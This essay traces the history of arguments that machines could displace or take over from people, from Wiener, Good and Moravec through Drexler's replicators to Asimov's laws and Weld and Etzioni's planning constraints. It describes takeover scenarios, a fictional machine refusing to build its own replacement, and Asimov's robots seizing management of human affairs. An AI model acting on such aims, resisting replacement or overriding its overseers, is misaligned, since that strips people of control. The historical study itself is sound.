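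Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. The sorcerer's apprentice tells a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

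A machine does serious harm only if its purpose is wrong and nobody stops it in time. The operator needs both a switch and the knowledge of when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. The bottle factory illustrates this problem better than the worry about speed, since its owner had plenty of time to stop production but did not know that he should have done so six months earlier.

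Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. This is a different danger from the bottle factory, which has no wishes of its own and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. The comparison is also weaker, because the Greek had his own wishes before anyone enslaved him.

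### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints a passage from the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out nothing that was not put into it. He argued that any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

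This answers the comparison with slaves well, but it would not have troubled Butler's professor, who accepted that people are mechanical. It also does not address the bottle factory, where the problem arose because the machine followed its owner's instruction to make as many bottles as possible.

Three of the speakers in the BBC series had already disagreed about Samuel's main claim when discussing a remark by Ada Lovelace. Writing in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine, she had said that it could do only what we know how to order it to perform. As Jones recounts, the physicist Douglas Hartree accepted this. The mathematician Max Newman had reservations, because a program of moderate length could lead to calculations that its author could not predict. Turing rejected it. He said that a machine can do only what people order, but that they need not know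 the consequences of an order when they give it.

Turing's distinction separates two possible meanings of Samuel's claim. The first is that the program and the data together determine everything the machine does. This is true of an ordinary computer, but it does not make the machine safe, since the programmer may not be able to work out what the machine will do. The second is that programmers foresee what their machines will do, and Samuel's own program is a counterexample. He gave it the rules of checkers, a list of factors and a method for adjusting their weights, and it became a player that could beat him using weights he had not chosen.

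In using the phrase "subsidiary intentions," Samuel also conceded, apparently without noticing, that a machine could follow every rule correctly and still arrive at an aim its programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it. For example, a more capable version of the factory's controller might work out that it could make more bottles by buying up all the glass in the region. The owner never wanted this, although it follows from an instruction he gave. Later writers called such derived aims instrumental goals.

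Samuel was right that a machine's aims, including any malice, have to come from somewhere. Wiener's rule assumes the same, since there would be no point in choosing a machine's purpose carefully if the machine invented its own. They disagreed about how much a programmer can foresee. Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he still described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as an "obsession".

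### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the best-known early argument that machine intelligence would not stop near the human level. It takes him only a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

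1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

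The third step follows from the first two. If people managed to build the machine, a much better designer could presumably build a better one, unless the first was already close to the limit of what is possible. The explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, an assumption Good did not state. If each machine is 50 percent more capable than the one that designed it, the tenth successor will be about 58 times as capable as the first machine. If the first improvement is 50 percent and each later one is half the size of the one before, capability will never reach two and a half times its starting level. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine which pattern to expect.

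Good answered two objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He gave no evidence for that figure. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could add new equipment to itself and gradually improve beyond recognition. Yudkowsky later planned for a machine of this kind, which he called a seed AI.

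Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which people would teach much as they teach a child. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge repeated this forecast and Good's argument in *Technological Singularity*. No one built such a machine by the end of the century, but Good's argument does not depend on when it happens.

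I. J. Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would be beneficial. He began his paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early, nearly the opposite of Butler's call to destroy all machines. To estimate its value, he started from a claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. But he added that the value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant.

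The only safeguard in Good's argument is the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. People could rely on its answer only if it was already honest and cooperative, so they would need some control over it before they asked. The machine would also have to stay docile while it redesigned itself, or make sure that its successors were docile too. If Wiener was right that intelligence and subservience conflict, each improvement would make this condition harder to meet. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good had said more directly that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists that lecture as an early statement of the need for human-friendly goals.

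Wiener and Good both described dangers that do not involve natural selection. Wiener's requires only one badly instructed missile computer, and Good's only one ultraintelligent machine. Neither machine has to belong to a varied population or leave offspring. Good's machine may design successors, but they improve because a designer makes them better, and less successful designs do not need to die out. Von Neumann's machines could evolve by natural selection without being intelligent. Good came closest to Butler's conclusion when he wrote that people might become redundant, but he did not say that the machines would take anything people need to live.

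## Robots and replicators as competing species, 1986–2000

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that firms run by robots would bid up the price of the energy and land that people need to live. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularized the idea of building things atom by atom, described machines the size of bacteria that could starve or eat the whole biosphere without being intelligent.

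### The genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted a "genetic takeover". The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things to reproduce on Earth were clay crystals. In his theory, some clays began making organic molecules that helped the clay spread, until the molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed it. Moravec thought DNA was now in the same position as the clay and would be displaced by something it had helped to produce.

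Moravec argued that people inherit culture as well as genes. They once kept this inherited knowledge only in their heads, but now they also keep it in libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, though machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", because culture can then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

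Moravec's machines, like George Eliot's, would have no need of people, but that alone would not drive people extinct. Moravec wrote that the tide of cultural change would sweep the human race away, but he did not explain how this would happen until ten years later, in *Robot*.

### Four generations of robots

By the early 1990s a desk-sized computer at Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level, but engineers could barely build a robot to find and move the pieces. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, explained this gap by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, although until recently they had nothing to compare themselves with. He therefore expected robots to acquire abilities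 in roughly the order that animals had. He measured the robots' computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Generation | Period | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
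| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot that got stuck in a cramped kitchen would stay stuck until somebody moved the furniture or bought it new software. A second-generation robot would make several false starts and then probably find a way round. A third-generation robot would rehearse the job in an internal simulation and usually get it right the first time, and it could learn a task by watching someone do it. The fourth generation matters most for the argument about competition because its owners could give it instructions as general as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot".

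The figures for computing power rest on thin evidence. Moravec estimated that imitating the human retina would take a billion computations per second and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain, more than three times what he allotted to the fourth generation. In *Robot* he reached 100 trillion by a different method, which Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, describes in a review of the book. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte. He also noticed that personal computers, including early Macintoshes, seemed sluggish to their users when they had much more than a megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives 100 million MIPS, so the estimate depends partly on users' impressions of how fast their computers were.

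Case found little in the history of artificial intelligence to support Moravec's forecast. He reported that one commercial robot was taken out of service after a month because it fell down a staircase in a well-marked "no robot zone". But in 1995 a program from Moravec's university steered a vehicle from Washington to San Diego with a human in control less than 2 percent of the time, and Case agreed with Moravec that robots would soon make most labourers unemployable.

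By Moravec's timetable, households in 2026 would have owned general-purpose robots for years and would be getting models that learn a chore by watching it done. Most home robots still only vacuum floors or mow lawns.

### The Panama comparison

Moravec's best-known statement of the Darwinian argument is a passage in *Robot* (1998) that Joy (2000) quotes at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Moravec begins, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." He says that ten million years ago, sea separated North and South America, and the southern continent was populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals, which had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years.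 He concludes that in a completely free market, superior robots would surely do the same to people.

Most of this story is outdated or was never right. Geologists usput the final closing of the isthmus at about three million years ago, although some argue for a much earlier date. South America's largest plant-eaters, the ground sloths and several groups of hoofed animals, were placentals, not marsupials, and their ancestors had lived there for tens of millions of years. The big marsupial-like predators were in decline before northern cats and dogs arrived in any number, so the newcomers may have filled an existing gap.

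The replacement was also far slower and less complete than Moravec says. *Toxodon*, a native hoofed animal about as heavy as a rhinoceros, survived until roughly 12,000 years ago, when people already lived in South America. About a hundred species of opossum still live in Central and South America, and one has spread north as far as Canada.

Northern families did much better in the south than southern families did in the north. Palaeontologists still disagree about how much of this imbalance to attribute to competition and how much to predators or a changing climate. The case shows that newcomers can gain much ground over millions of years, but it does not support the claim of "almost never". The modern record of invasive species does not support it either, because introduced competitors cause far fewer extinctions than introduced predators.

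### Pricing people out

Moravec also gave an economic argument for his conclusion, independent of the marsupial example. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space. They would not be hostile to people, but their bidding would raise the prices of these resources until people could no longer afford to live.

A person might earn 200 a year and need 100 units of energy, including what goes into food, shelter and heating. The energy would cost half the person's income at a price of 1 per unit, and all of it at a price of 2. If robot firms arrive that can each turn a unit of energy into goods worth 5, they gain by paying any price below 5, and competition among them will push the price toward 5. At a price of 4, the person needs 400 to live and can buy only 50 units, even though nobody has attacked them, stolen anything or broken a contract.

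Owning part of the firms helps, but it protects people fully only if their income rises at least as fast as the price of what they need. With a fixed payment of another 200 a year, the person can just afford 100 units at a price of 4, but not at 5. Someone who owns a source that yields 100 units a year can live on it at any price.

This mechanism closely fits the ecological version of the argument. In a market, price plays the role of the competition coefficient in the Lotka–Volterra equations. A robot can reduce people's supply of bread without eating any if the firm that owns it will pay more for a wheat field, perhaps as a site for solar panels.

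In 1993 Moravec pointed out that people who sell services to one another ultimately earn their living from customers who work in farming and manufacturing. If robots did all of that work, they would not spend their earnings on haircuts or concerts, and money would stop flowing back to everybody else. Prices of basic goods would collapse, and robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody had the money to buy. Moravec called this a "ridiculous extreme" and admitted that it left out the shareholders.

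In 1993 Moravec assumed that robots would consume almost nothing, but in *Robot* he assumed that they would consume everything they could get. The later assumption fits better with competition, because a firm that leaves cheap energy unused will grow more slowly than one that uses it.

Moravec limited his prediction to a completely free market. He thought that governments could tax robot industries to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

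### Hanson's replies

Moravec sent a draft of *The Age of Robots* to a mailing list run by the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for life extension and advanced technology. Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, reviewed it there on 25 July 1993 (Extropians Digest, 1993). He called Moravec sloppier in economics than in physics. Hanson objected that even if robots did not buy haircuts, their owners would, with the money the robots earned. He added that people could prepare for a fall in the value of their labour by owning other things, and that if they did, a large rise in the productivity of capital need not produce large inequalities.

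Moravec answered the next day, also in Extropians Digest. He said that Hanson was thinking of his forward-looking friends, and that most people have relatives who could not survive if they had to invest successfully to eat. He added that even clever investors make mistakes or have bad luck, and that someone whose investments fell to zero when labour was almost worthless could not recover. This is why Moravec wanted taxes to support people. His argument is a good one about individuals, but it does not show that people as a whole would lose their property.

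Hanson later put the question into a mathematical model. He announced the results on the same list in September 1998, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and the later version is Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The simplest form of the model starts from a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson's one unusual step is to write L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it.

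In Hanson's model, while intelligent machines are too expensive to build, computers make human work more valuable, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of ordinary computing equipment. After that, wages fall with the price of computers. Hanson remarks that they might well fall below what a human needs to live, if machines can run on less.

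The growth rate of output is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7 percent. Before machine intelligence, this gives

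g = (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48 ≈ 4.3 percent a year.

After machine intelligence, people are a negligible part of the workforce, so labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from α to γ. The result is

g = (1 + 0 + 9.4) / 0.23 ≈ 45 percent a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over ten years at these rates, wages would fall to one thirty-second of their starting level, and people who lived on them would starve. Output would grow about ninetyfold. If people kept a constant fraction of all capital, their income from it would grow by the same factor, and each person would be more than 70 times as rich.

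One reader thought the paper predicted poverty for everyone. Hanson replied that he had not predicted this. His results were consistent both with humans getting all the consumption and with humans getting no more per head than the machines. Bryan Caplan, another economist, later wrote at Econlib that in Hanson's view intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people continued to live well above it.

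People might also still earn wages if customers value being served by a real person. In Hanson's model, if labour's exponent falls only to 0.05, wages rise with output again and the economy doubles every 27 months.

The outcome then depends on whether people can keep a constant fraction of capital, which Hanson assumes and does not derive. Hardin's savings bank example suggests why they might not. If machines that own themselves reinvest everything and their capital grows at 45 percent a year, while people's capital grows at only 40 percent because they spend some of their returns, the ratio of human to machine wealth falls by a factor of about 12 in fifty years. People could still afford far more of anything factories can make than before. But the machines could outbid them for anything in fixed supply, so Moravec's argument applies again to those goods. Hanson's model has no separate term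 for land or energy, so it cannot settle the point.

Economists who include natural resources have not settled the question either. A recent restatement, Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats land and energy as the likely long-run constraints, because investment cannot expand them, and finds it highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below subsistence. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Both forecasts concern wages, which people who own enough land do not need.

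### Selection among machines in space

Moravec expected competition to be strongest away from Earth. In *The Age of Robots*, he predicted that high taxes and the dangers of large experiments would push companies to move their research to asteroids, where a small colony of robots could build whatever it needed from local rock and sunlight. Eventually some parent companies would fail, leaving their research divisions with no owner. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

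He named these machines Exes, short for ex-companies and ex-humans, since people who wanted to become machines would also have to leave Earth. Exes would turn all the nearby material into more machinery and use all the available sunlight to run it. He expected little open warfare, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can consume the wreckage. But an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably become their raw material, as would humans who waited too long to leave Earth. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, had already predicted that as unclaimed territory ran short, success would depend more and more on putting the same matter and space to finer use, which is close to how ecologists define a superior competitor.

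Moravec argued that natural selection would still apply to Exes, even though they would redesign themselves deliberately, because no mind can foresee the behaviour of things more complex than itself. Exes would make mistakes, and those that made too many would die. He expected each Ex to change its detailed design all the time but rarely alter its "constitution", the set of basic principles underneath that design. Constitutions would occasionally change, by accident or after long study, and those that served their owners better would become more common. He called constitutions both the DNA and the moral code of the world after biology.

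This meets Lewontin's conditions if constitutions pass from one Ex to another, as Moravec says they will when large Exes divide or set up colonies. But he also says that Exes will mostly rebuild themselves and seldom reproduce. To that extent, the process only determines which Exes survive, and the improvements would come mainly from the Exes' own designers, much as in Good's intelligence explosion.

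Moravec expected selection to favour trustworthy Exes over ruthless ones. An immortal being that can remember billions of others has good reason to protect its reputation, and he thought cheats would find far fewer partners. Hendrycks later argued that selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. Both predictions may be right, because a reputation for fair dealing is worth having only among those who can offer something in return. An Ex could therefore be honest with other Exes and still use unprotected humans as a source of carbon.

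Hanson found the contrast between Earth and space in Moravec's scheme hard to believe. Voters on Earth keep robots under strict laws and live on taxes from them, while robots in space are unrestricted. Hanson asked why people with the power to enforce such laws on Earth would not enforce them in the rest of the solar system, and why a slow-growing welfare state would survive on Earth if competition eliminates such states in space. He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had set one on Earth and the other in space.

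Moravec largely conceded the point. He replied that in the easiest future, robots simply take over as soon as they can, and "biology is a dead duck". His own scheme would hold them off a little longer in one unusual place, Earth, which he thought would be organized well enough to defend itself, but only temporarily. He therefore saw the taxes that were to save people from being priced out as a way to delay the robots' takeover, not prevent it.

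In May 2000, Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, raised the possibility that people might still survive in a niche the machines had no use for. He pointed out that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, and wondered whether beings who refuse to change might find a niche too. Hanson replied that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago survive today, so the chance of reaching such a niche may be small. The day before, Hanson had praised a passage in which Moravec argues that every niche attracts better competitors and predators over time. But most of those ancient species disappeared over millions of years, and many left descendants, so their record is a poor guide to what might happen to people in a century.

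### Drexler's replicators

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes a threat to the whole biosphere. The book is about assemblers, hypothetical machines small enough to build things by placing individual atoms. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator, a microscopic version of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine.

Drexler supposed a replicator of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second. It would need 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. Put one in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and there are two after 1,000 seconds, four after 2,000 and eight after 3,000. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, long enough for 36 doublings:

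2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

In Drexler's example, there would be about 69 billion replicators by the end of the first working day. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, except that the bottle supplying them would have run dry long before. Drexler used the example to show how fast replicators can multiply and how completely they depend on supplies.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, note that calculations like Drexler's treat the machines as immortal, when each would probably break down or become too damaged to continue after some number of copies. Even a severe limit would change the timing more than the outcome. If each machine builds two copies, one every 1,000 seconds, and then stops, ten hours produce about 63 million machines, roughly a thousandth of Drexler's figure, but the total passes 69 billion about four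 hours later.

Drexler warned of two kinds of replicators that could live outdoors. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the ground with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything could spread on the wind like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

The artificial plants are a textbook case of competitive exclusion. Most crops store around 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, and solar cells were already capturing more than ten times as much. Plants have no other source of energy, so they would compete with the replicators for nearly everything they live on. People would starve because the artificial plants had displaced their crops, even if the replicators did not affect people directly. The artificial bacteria are more like predators, since they would eat living things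 instead of taking their resources.

Drexler's replicators would not need to be intelligent. He called the scenario "gray goo" to emphasize that replicators able to destroy all life could be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass, though they need not be gray or gooey. They would be superior only in their ability to outcompete other life. Moravec wrote as if the winners of such a competition would also have superior minds, which is partly why he welcomed robots as worthy successors. Drexler's example shows that selection does not guarantee successors of any worth.

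### Tierra

A few years later the ecologist Thomas Ray, who had studied rainforest plants, watched replicators compete inside a computer. He wrote a program called Tierra and first ran it successfully in January 1990. He treated the computer's memory as living space and its processing time as energy. He put a single program, 80 instructions long, into the empty memory. All it could do was copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved a free stretch of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and then released the copy as an independent program.

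Ray made the copying slightly unreliable and occasionally altered instructions at random, so the programs varied. When memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Tierra therefore had variation, inheritance, differences in reproduction and limited space. Ray did not specify which programs to favour, and any program that left more copies became more common.

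A program of 45 instructions soon appeared. It had lost its copying instructions and could not reproduce alone, but it could run those of a longer neighbour. This parasite multiplied quickly because it was so short. When parasites became too common, they ran out of hosts and declined. Then hosts appeared that the parasites could not exploit. Later, programs that Ray called hyperparasites let a parasite start to use their copying instructions, then captured its processing time to copy themselves. In some runs, evolution also produced programs of only 22 instructions that could reproduce on their own.

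Tierra is much better evidence than Panama for the evolutionary version of the argument. It shows that software can evolve by natural selection, and that selection can produce exploitation that nobody designed or wanted. Ray wrote no instruction to steal, and only set up conditions that rewarded copying and allowed errors.

Tierra is weaker evidence for the rest of Moravec's forecast. Its programs became shorter and faster at copying themselves, but none became intelligent, because intelligence would not have helped them copy themselves. They also posed no danger outside the computer, because Ray had written them for a simulated machine with its own instruction set and they could not have run on other computers. A population of useful AI systems would differ on both points, since customers would reward ability and the systems would have to work in the real world.

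### How fast replicators could eat the biosphere

Drexler calculated how fast replicators could multiply in a bottle containing everything they need. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined how fast they could eat an ecosystem, which he called "ecophagy". He found several limits on its speed, including how quickly replicators can travel, which chemical elements they need and how well living things resist them.

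Travel time alone would soon stop replicators from doubling every 1,000 seconds. Those in the middle of a colony would soon be surrounded by other replicators, so growth would continue only at the edge. If the wind carried them from a single starting point at 10 metres per second, they would take about 23 days to reach the other side of the Earth. An attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places at once.

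Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas estimated that converting living matter into replicators would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, nearly all of which would end up as heat. The dry weight of all living things is roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting all of it would release about 10²³ joules. The Earth absorbs that much energy from the Sun in nine or ten days. Replicators that did this in ten days, as Drexler's bacteria might, would therefore double the heat reaching the planet during that time.

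Anyone monitoring the Earth by satellite would notice this heat. Replicators could stay cooler by working more slowly, but then people would have longer to find them by other means. Freitas calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he thought was close to the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he had examined early enough to mount a defence.

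Detection helps only if a defence is ready. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas thought that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Twenty months is a short time if engineers have to invent the countermeasures first, though it is a long time for a government that has already prepared them.

Freitas also considered an "aerovore", a replicator that lives on air. It would take carbon from carbon dioxide, hydrogen from water vapour, and oxygen and nitrogen directly, so it would not need to consume living things. Finney (2000) found it the most interesting of the scenarios but questioned whether anyone could build it. Most sizeable designs at the time needed heavier atoms, such as metals, and air contains almost none of these in usable form.

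Drexler came to regard runaway replicators as a distraction. In 2004 he published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), refers to an "overactive fear" of gray goo. Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturing doesn't require a machine that can live and reproduce on its own. Such a machine is needlessly complicated and inefficient, as a car would be if it had to forage for fuel and give birth to other cars. They recommended desktop factories with specialized machines fixed in place and conveyor belts to carry parts between them.

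*Engines of Creation* discussed gray goo in only two paragraphs and a note, but a magazine made the term famous, and Drexler said in 2004 that he wished he had never used it. He backed away from the idea that replicators would escape by accident. A desktop factory cannot escape and survive in the wild, but its existence would not stop someone from building a free-living replicator as a weapon, and Drexler considered arms control a far more serious problem than accidents.

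## Safeguards proposed before Friendly AI, 1942–1999

The argument that superior machines would displace people assumes that nothing will restrain them. Several authors proposed restraints before anyone used the term "Friendly AI". Isaac Asimov imagined robots with built-in obedience. Drexler wanted to seal off dangerous machines and use independently built ones to check one another. Moravec expected voters to control robot firms through law and taxes, and I. J. Good suggested a moral rule for the strong. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought competition among people would defeat most such plans.

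### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, when he was 20 and tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers. A well-known example was Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which mass-produced artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Asimov wanted his robots to be engineers' products with safety features. He and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out three laws, which he first published in the story "Runaround" in 1942:

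1. A robot may not injure a human, or let a human come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey humans, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, except where doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Robots that reliably followed these laws would not displace people. The First Law would stop them from attacking anyone, and its clause about failing to act would stop them from taking so much farmland that people starved. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, but these robots would give up their own survival whenever a human needed or ordered it.

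"Runaround" is about a conflict between the Second and Third Laws. On Mercury, a man casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous to it. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law. It advances until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, and ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal. A stronger order would have brought it closer. One of the men finally puts himself in danger, and the First Law overrides the other two.

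As written, the laws don't permit this deadlock, because the Second Law always outranks the Third. The robot gets stuck because its brain weighs the laws against each other instead of ranking them strictly. But a robot that always put the First Law first could hardly move, because almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody.

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about controlling machines. He found that many of the failures in them came from the wording. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because robots are much stronger than people. The word "human" is a more serious problem, because whoever programs the definition decides whom the robot protects.

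Robots can also cause harm because they lack information or because their laws have been changed. In one story, someone has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it, and the drinker dies although neither robot knowingly broke the First Law. In another, the First Law no longer forbids robots to let a person come to harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall. Clarke took this as a reason to audit robots, because a small change to the laws can remove most of the protection they provide.

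In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which put humanity as a whole above any individual. In his fiction, the robots work out this law themselves and conclude that they are best qualified to apply it. They begin managing human affairs, and people become comfortable and stagnant. Every robot is trying to protect people, but the result is close to what Butler's professor feared when he warned that the servant gradually becomes the master.

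Clarke also wrote out laws that the stories seemed to take for granted. One forbids a robot to help design or make any robot not subject to the laws. Without it, the laws might last only one generation, because robots that obeyed them could build successors that did not. This law binds only robots, so Clarke added that governments would have to make it illegal for human manufacturers to leave the laws out.

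He concluded that a set of rules cannot reliably constrain robots. Fiction is weak evidence for this, because Asimov's plots depended on things going wrong. But the stories identify kinds of failure, some of which turned up outside fiction. *Beyond Asimov*, a later critique, finds that the laws run into problems immediately with real robots, which have limited resources and work in uncertain, changing situations. It proposes replacing them with laws based on what people and robots can realistically do together.

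### Weld and Etzioni's planning program

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn Asimov's idea into conditions that a program could check. They were concerned with "softbots", programs that carry out orders on a user's computer. A softbot told to bring a disk below 90 percent full might delete irreplaceable files. This is the same problem as in Wiener's bottle factory, where the machine ruined its owner by doing what he asked.

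A planning program starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with the changes it makes. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of condition:

- A "dont-disturb" condition must stay true throughout the plan if it was true at the start. It overrides the user's orders.
- A "restore" condition may become false along the way, but the program should make it true again by the end. The user's orders override it.

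For a plan of n actions, W₀ is the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ is the state after the j-th action. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ. It satisfies restore(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires that instance to be false.

Suppose a disk holds 1,000 megabytes and 940 are in use. The only file large enough to solve the problem is paper.tex, at 50 megabytes. The user has given the program a dont-disturb condition that applies to every file: either the file is on backup tape, or it still exists on the disk. The condition is true of paper.tex at the start, because the file exists. Deleting the file would make the condition false unless a copy is on tape, and no copy is. Before the program can add the deletion to its plan, it has to find one of four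 repairs:

1. **Disavow** the conflict, if the harmful change had already happened before the plan began. This doesn't apply, because the file still exists.
2. **Confront** it, if the action causes harm only in certain circumstances, by preventing those circumstances. This doesn't apply either, because deletion always removes the file.
3. **Evade** it, by making the condition true in another way. The program can copy paper.tex to tape first.
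4. **Refuse** the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The program therefore copies the file and then deletes it, which leaves the disk 89 percent full. If the tape drive is broken, the program has to refuse. If it can't free the space any other way, the disk stays 94 percent full and the user's order goes unfulfilled.

A restore condition suits less serious matters. A program that searches old mail has to uncompress the files to read them, and a restore condition makes it compress them again afterwards. If the program can only carry out the user's order by leaving one file uncompressed, it leaves that file uncompressed.

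Dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, however many the user writes, because they forbid only new damage. A program that does nothing satisfies them all. The robot in "Runaround" could not stay idle, because its orders required it to act. Weld and Etzioni avoided contradictions partly by leaving out Asimov's clause about failing to act. They considered having the program also prevent harm by other people and programs, but they expected users to find this "extremely annoying". A program with incomplete information might also spend all its time looking for dangers and do no useful work.

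Checking an action against a condition takes time proportional to the number of changes the action makes multiplied by the number of parts in the condition. An action with 5 changes and a condition with 4 parts require about 20 comparisons, and 100 such conditions require about 2,000. These checks take little computation, but their effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action removes every plan that depended on it, which can shorten the search for a safe plan, make it much longer, or in some cases prevent it from ever ending.

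Cleaning up takes little work if most actions are easy to reverse, as they are with files and in kitchens. However, the program plans how to reach the goal before it plans how to clean up, so it may choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when a cleaner one was available. Revisiting the earlier choices could fix this, but might require an exhaustive search.

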